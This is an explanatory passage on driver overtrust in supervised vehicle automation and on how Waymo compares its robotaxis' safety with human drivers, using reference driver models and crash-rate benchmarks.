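The 28% is not an estimate of how often drivers would crash in traffic. The participants knew they were in an experiment, and some said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other people do. Even for this test, a sample of 76 gives an uncertainty range of roughly 19% to 39%.

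The experiments also had no comparison group of people driving the car themselves. Some of those drivers might also have hit a bag that appeared three seconds ahead, so we can't tell how many of the 21 crashes the automation caused.

Lee and colleagues did make this comparison, in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Their 48 participants drove through a town both manually and with hands-off supervised automation, and met pedestrians and oncoming cars that might cross their path. When driving manually, most people acted before a possible hazard became a real one, but with automation they tended to wait until it had. The researchers had told them that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard, so a false belief about its abilities is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Having to take over from a machine may delay people even when they know they must. However, the researchers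 note that earlier simulator studies had found no major difference in hazard perception between manual and supervised driving.

Other research suggests that trust can grow quickly and survive a failure:

- In *Do you trust me?* (2023), people rode in a seemingly automated car on public roads for a couple of hours before it swerved to avoid a sudden hazard. Most did not intervene. The researchers took this as a sign of trust but did not measure trust with a questionnaire, and in this case the car was handling the hazard.
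- Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found that trust dropped immediately after a simulated automation failure and then recovered fully. This fits the drivers who ignored the lane drift and later hit the bag. However, the simulated system was Level 3, which lets drivers do other things until they have to take over.

There is also evidence of inattention in everyday use. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024), users of supervised systems described not paying attention, or forgetting to nudge the wheel while they listened to music or talked on the phone. Pipkorn and colleagues also point to American crash investigations that found long periods of hands-off driving. These accounts confirm that people supervise badly on real roads, but not that they often watch a threat and wait for the car to deal with it. The test-track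 study shows that this can happen even after training, so a manufacturer that relies on every driver as a backup has to allow for it.

Making the automation seem less perfect might help. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers would steer more often and trust the car less if it kept to its lane less precisely. If they trusted it too little, though, they would switch the automation off.

### Detecting a mismatch before it matters

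A car could also try to identify drivers who are likely to wait too long. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, looked for warning signs in the half hour before the conflict. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, the study found three: looking at the road too little, a very high percent road centre, and slow responses to attention reminders. The first was the most common, seen in 70% of the drivers who crashed.

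Victor's earlier warning algorithm treated the second sign as evidence of cognitive distraction. When a driver is supervising automation, the same sign may mean that the driver is staring ahead without preparing to act.

In April 2020 the European Patent Office published a patent application for a related method, *System and method for detecting and/or preventing automation expectation mismatch in vehicle*. The system tracks the driver's gaze, calculates the driver's level of attention to the road ahead, and signals an elevated risk of mismatch if that level falls below a threshold.

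The three signs come from only 21 crashes in one staged situation, so they may fit these drivers better than others. A useful warning would also have to stay off for most drivers who would have avoided the object anyway.

### Driving as prediction

*Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2018) offers a general theory of driving that could explain why a driver would look straight at an obstacle and not react. The paper applies predictive processing, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain constantly predicts sensory input and tries to reduce the difference between its predictions and the actual input. Victor is the last of the seven authors, and the paper does not separate their contributions.

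A driver can reduce this prediction error in two ways. Suppose she is following a car at a steady distance and predicts that it will stay the same size in her view. If it starts to grow, she can change her prediction and accept that the gap is closing, or she can brake, which makes the car stop growing. In this theory, drivers respond to looming only when they did not expect it.

In one example from the paper, a real near crash, a driver approached a truck that was leaving the road. She did not slow down, presumably because she expected it to be gone in time. Another vehicle blocked the truck, and she reacted only when the truck failed to move away. Her reaction looks slow when measured from the first sign of danger, but it may have been normal when measured from the moment her prediction failed.

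Automation can create the same delay. In the invented example below, which uses inverse time to collision, the driver acts when the actual value exceeds her prediction by 0.3 per second.

| What the driver expects | Predicted value | Value at which she acts | Time to collision left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap will stay constant | 0 | 0.3 | 3.3 seconds |
| The car will let the gap close for a while, then brake | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 seconds |

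In this theory, the brain also multiplies each prediction error by its confidence in the prediction, called *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance it expects. Engström and colleagues treat trust in automation as high precision in predictions about what the car will do. Drivers look around partly to reduce uncertainty, so a driver who is already certain has little reason to check the road.

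This may be why unfamiliar conditions can make people safer. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, crashes fell and took two years to return to their earlier level. Engström and colleagues suggest that drivers were less sure of their predictions and so took more care until the new arrangement became familiar.

The theory is broad enough to explain the test-track results in several ways. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that high-trust drivers may have expected the car to brake, been slower to build up evidence that something was wrong, or stopped predicting the car's moment-to-moment movements. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Engström and colleagues presented their account as a first exploration and acknowledged that it overlaps with older ideas such as mental models and situation awareness. A conceptual account is hard to refute until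 someone turns it into a model that makes numerical predictions. Schumann, Engström and colleagues have since built such a model for drivers avoiding a collision, in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2026).

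## Waymo and the comparison with human drivers

Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so no one on board can fail to supervise the car as the drivers on Volvo's test track did. Victor's work at Waymo instead concerns how to tell whether the taxis drive more safely than people do.

Victor had joined Waymo by autumn 2020, when he and four co-authors published *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). According to Swiss Re, he oversees safety research, advises on crash data, crash causes and injury severity, and coordinates best practices within Waymo and in outside industry standards groups. According to his AutoSens speaker biography, Automotive News named him its safety innovation executive of the year in 2021.

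The 2020 paper covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix with trained operators behind the wheel, and only 65,000 without them. The operators took over when they saw trouble, which hid what the software would have done. Schwall and colleagues therefore simulated the next few seconds as if the operator had not intervened. Where the simulated car's path overlapped with another road user's, a model estimated how that person would have responded. They counted 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones, and expected none to cause severe injuries. Nearly all involved a mistake or a traffic violation by another road user.

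Victor described Waymo's later approach in an undated talk, given after the company had passed 10 million rider-only miles (miles driven with no human behind the wheel). In the slides, *Carefully managing risk as we scale*, he separates evidence of how the system handles a single conflict from evidence of how often the whole fleet crashes. He also wants the system to show "drivership", which means driving as other people expect a good driver to.

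### NIEON, the driver who never looks away

Waymo judges how its system handles a single conflict by comparing it with a reference model, a computer model of how a specified human driver would respond. The first reference model it used was NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* describes the NIEON driver as never drunk or sleepy and always looking at the path ahead, which no real person manages all the time.

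The NIEON model needs a realistic reaction time. In a laboratory, researchers can measure reaction time from the moment a brake light comes on, but a conflict on the road often develops gradually. NIEON therefore measures it from the moment of surprise, when events depart from what the driver expected. This builds on the idea of driving as prediction, which Victor and Johan Engström had worked on earlier. The modelled response is fast if the vehicle ahead brakes abruptly and slower if the danger builds gradually. According to the reference in Victor's slides, Engström and three other colleagues developed the timing method, and Victor was not an author.

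Once NIEON reacts, the comparison uses the best result from three attempts: braking, braking while steering left, and braking while steering right. This favours the human side, since a real driver gets only one attempt.

Victor co-wrote the study that tested Waymo's system against NIEON. The team reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, and put each simulated driver in the place of the road user who had to respond to someone else's mistake. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, report these results for 16 conflicts:

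| | NIEON | Waymo's system |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 10 (62.5%) | 12 (75%) |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 84% | 93% |

The difference in avoided crashes is only two, and all 16 conflicts come from one city. Waymo also ran the simulations itself. The engineering society SAE published the paper in April 2026, but Waymo had released the same results in 2022, so they provide little evidence about Waymo's current software.

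NIEON also falls short of an ideal driver. Its definition rules out looking away, sleepiness and intoxication, but not thinking about something else while looking straight ahead. The model responds only after a conflict has begun, whereas a good driver often slows down early enough to prevent one. Waymo reports that its system prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal crashes in Chandler without any urgent manoeuvre.

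### ReD, a driver who can anticipate

In June 2026, Waymo announced a successor called ReD, for "Reference Driver", which can also model how a competent driver avoids getting into a conflict. Waymo developed it with Delft University of Technology, and *Nature Communications* published the research. Victor is not among the seven authors listed on the preprint by Schumann and colleagues. The model repeats four steps:

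1. **Look.** It registers how large the other vehicle appears and how fast it is growing. Like a human eye, it misses very slow growth.
2. **Predict.** It imagines several paths the other vehicle might take, favouring those that follow the traffic rules. Once the vehicle breaks a rule, the model stops assuming that it will behave.
3. **Add up surprise.** It measures how badly its current plan fits what a driver wants, such as staying in lane and not colliding, and keeps a running total.
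4. **Choose.** When the total reaches a threshold, it drops the plan and looks for a better combination of braking and steering.

The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a third situation, in which a car failed to give way at an intersection. The model reproduced human responses there too, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the two situations it was adjusted to match.

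Waymo says ReD is fully automated and does not rely on hand-coded rules, so it could run on thousands of scenarios. In the research version, however, the team chose the relevant traffic rules separately for each situation. Waymo's announcement did not report how its own system performed against ReD. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can examine the model.

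### Counting crashes per mile

Reference models test only the situations that someone chooses to simulate. Crash rates cover everything that happens on the road, but using them requires a human benchmark, which is a crash rate for human drivers comparable with the fleet's.

Victor is the last-named author of the 2024 paper that set out Waymo's benchmarks, and of the comparisons at 7.1 million rider-only miles (2024) and 56.7 million (2025). Kristofer Kusano, a Waymo researcher, is the first author of both comparisons. They use this formula:

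reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crash rate ÷ human benchmark rate)

Estimates of the reduction in injury crashes have stayed close to 80% as the mileage has grown. Victor's slides gave 85%, citing a 2023 version of the first comparison. The version published in 2024 gave 80%, according to Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). At 56.7 million miles the estimate was 79%, Waymo told Claims Journal for *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

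In September 2026, Waymo published figures for 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They show 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, or 841 fewer. The unrounded reduction is 82.12%, so human drivers would have had about 841 ÷ 0.8212 = 1,024 such crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had about 183. The same calculation gives the other counts in this table:

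| Crashes involving | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate | Reduction | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 1,024 | 183 |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 437 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 58 | 3 |

The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo did especially well at intersections, with 15 injury crashes between vehicles against 404 expected. The difference was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169 expected.

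### Rules for a fair comparison

In January 2024, researchers from industry, insurers and universities met in Washington to discuss how to make such comparisons. Some of them then wrote the *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of 15 recommendations for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE). Victor and three Waymo colleagues were among the 15 authors, as were employees of Cruise, then a competing robotaxi company, and the insurer Swiss Re.

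The main recommendation is that the human and automated data should measure the same thing. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had a crash after 100. A robotaxi that collides with someone else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than they did, but it would look twice as dangerous if researchers compared its rate with one crash per 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes in both the human and the automated data.

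The checklist also advises researchers to state their uncertainty and, where they can't remove a bias, to err towards underestimating the automated system's safety. Waymo says its method follows the checklist. That is some reassurance when a company is analysing its own product, though Waymo's staff helped to write the checklist. The data on injury crashes come from reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

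### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This estimate is national and may not fit the five cities. Without the correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries.

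The correction matters more for Waymo's claim on 24 September 2026 that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. Waymo called this figure conservative because it assumed only one injured person per crash. But 841 is an estimate, not a minimum, and it would be about 513 without the correction.

A robotaxi often drives with nobody inside, so fewer people are there to get hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes in a sample of 167 involved an empty automated car. Someone was injured in 44% of the crashes with passengers in the car and 14% of those without. If the empty cars had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, there would have been about 1.56 times as many injury crashes. That ratio would raise Waymo's 183 injury crashes to about 285 and lower the reduction to 72%. If the correction for unreported crashes were also removed, the reduction would be 59%.

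This estimate is rough because the sample includes other companies, and because trips with passengers may differ from trips without them. Waymo also has a good reply, because airbag crashes were down by 82% too, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

**Differences between cities.** For injury crashes, the reduction varies widely:

| City | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate | Reduction |
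|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% |

Most of this variation comes from the human rates. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense areas tend to have more crashes. It cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. But even against the Phoenix benchmark, the lowest of the five, Waymo's overall rate would be 66% lower.

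The benchmark is the average driver, so it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) called "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". Waymo replies that the average shows what happens when its cars replace the driving that people do. A crash rate for sober, attentive drivers would also be hard to calculate, because nobody records how many miles they drive. NIEON partly provides a comparison with such drivers, but only in simulation.

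Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, led by Swiss Re, that covers 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall. The better safety equipment in newer cars explains little of this difference, because Waymo still had 90% fewer such claims than drivers of recent models.

### Deaths, and errors without a crash

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not yet driven far enough for a clear result. Even for serious injuries and deaths combined, it had only about three crashes, compared with 58 expected. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. This is strong evidence of a reduction in the combined category, but the reduction in deaths alone could be different. Scanlon and colleagues warn against extrapolating from less severe crashes to more severe ones because their causes can differ.

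Crash rates also don't measure dangerous driving that happens not to hurt anyone. In *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, Turnbull (2026) mentions reports of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, entering an active crime scene and driving into floodwater. Victor's idea of drivership covers some of this behaviour, but his slides give no measure for it.

### A check from outside Waymo

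In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, published its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used crash reports from 2021 to 2024. They read the description of each automated-vehicle crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. At least two of the three had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case.

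They judged 22% of 736 crashes to be definitely or possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate is 68% lower, or roughly 60% to 76% lower allowing for chance in its crash count. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own result.

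IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also gives different reductions by city: 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the overall human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one crash more or less would change the result greatly. Waymo's later figures for Austin cover 21 million miles.

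The judgement about which crashes to count is the weakest part of the method. The companies write the descriptions themselves and can leave things out. Jang had a language model apply a similar test to crashes whose reports named a police agency outside the description. It classified 47% of them as not reportable, almost always because the description did not mention the police. But Waymo would have matched the human rate only if it had about 203 reportable crashes, which would mean the researchers missed more than two for every one they counted.

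The study is independent of Waymo's analysis, but two of its three authors, Eric Teoh and David Kidd, wrote the RAVE checklist with Victor. Another co-author of the checklist was Carol Flannagan, the University of Michigan researcher whose praise for the methods and results appears in Waymo's *From the road* (2026). The IIHS team also had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures, because American rules require robotaxi companies to report crashes but not miles. The team could not calculate a crash rate for any other company because none had published enough mileage data.
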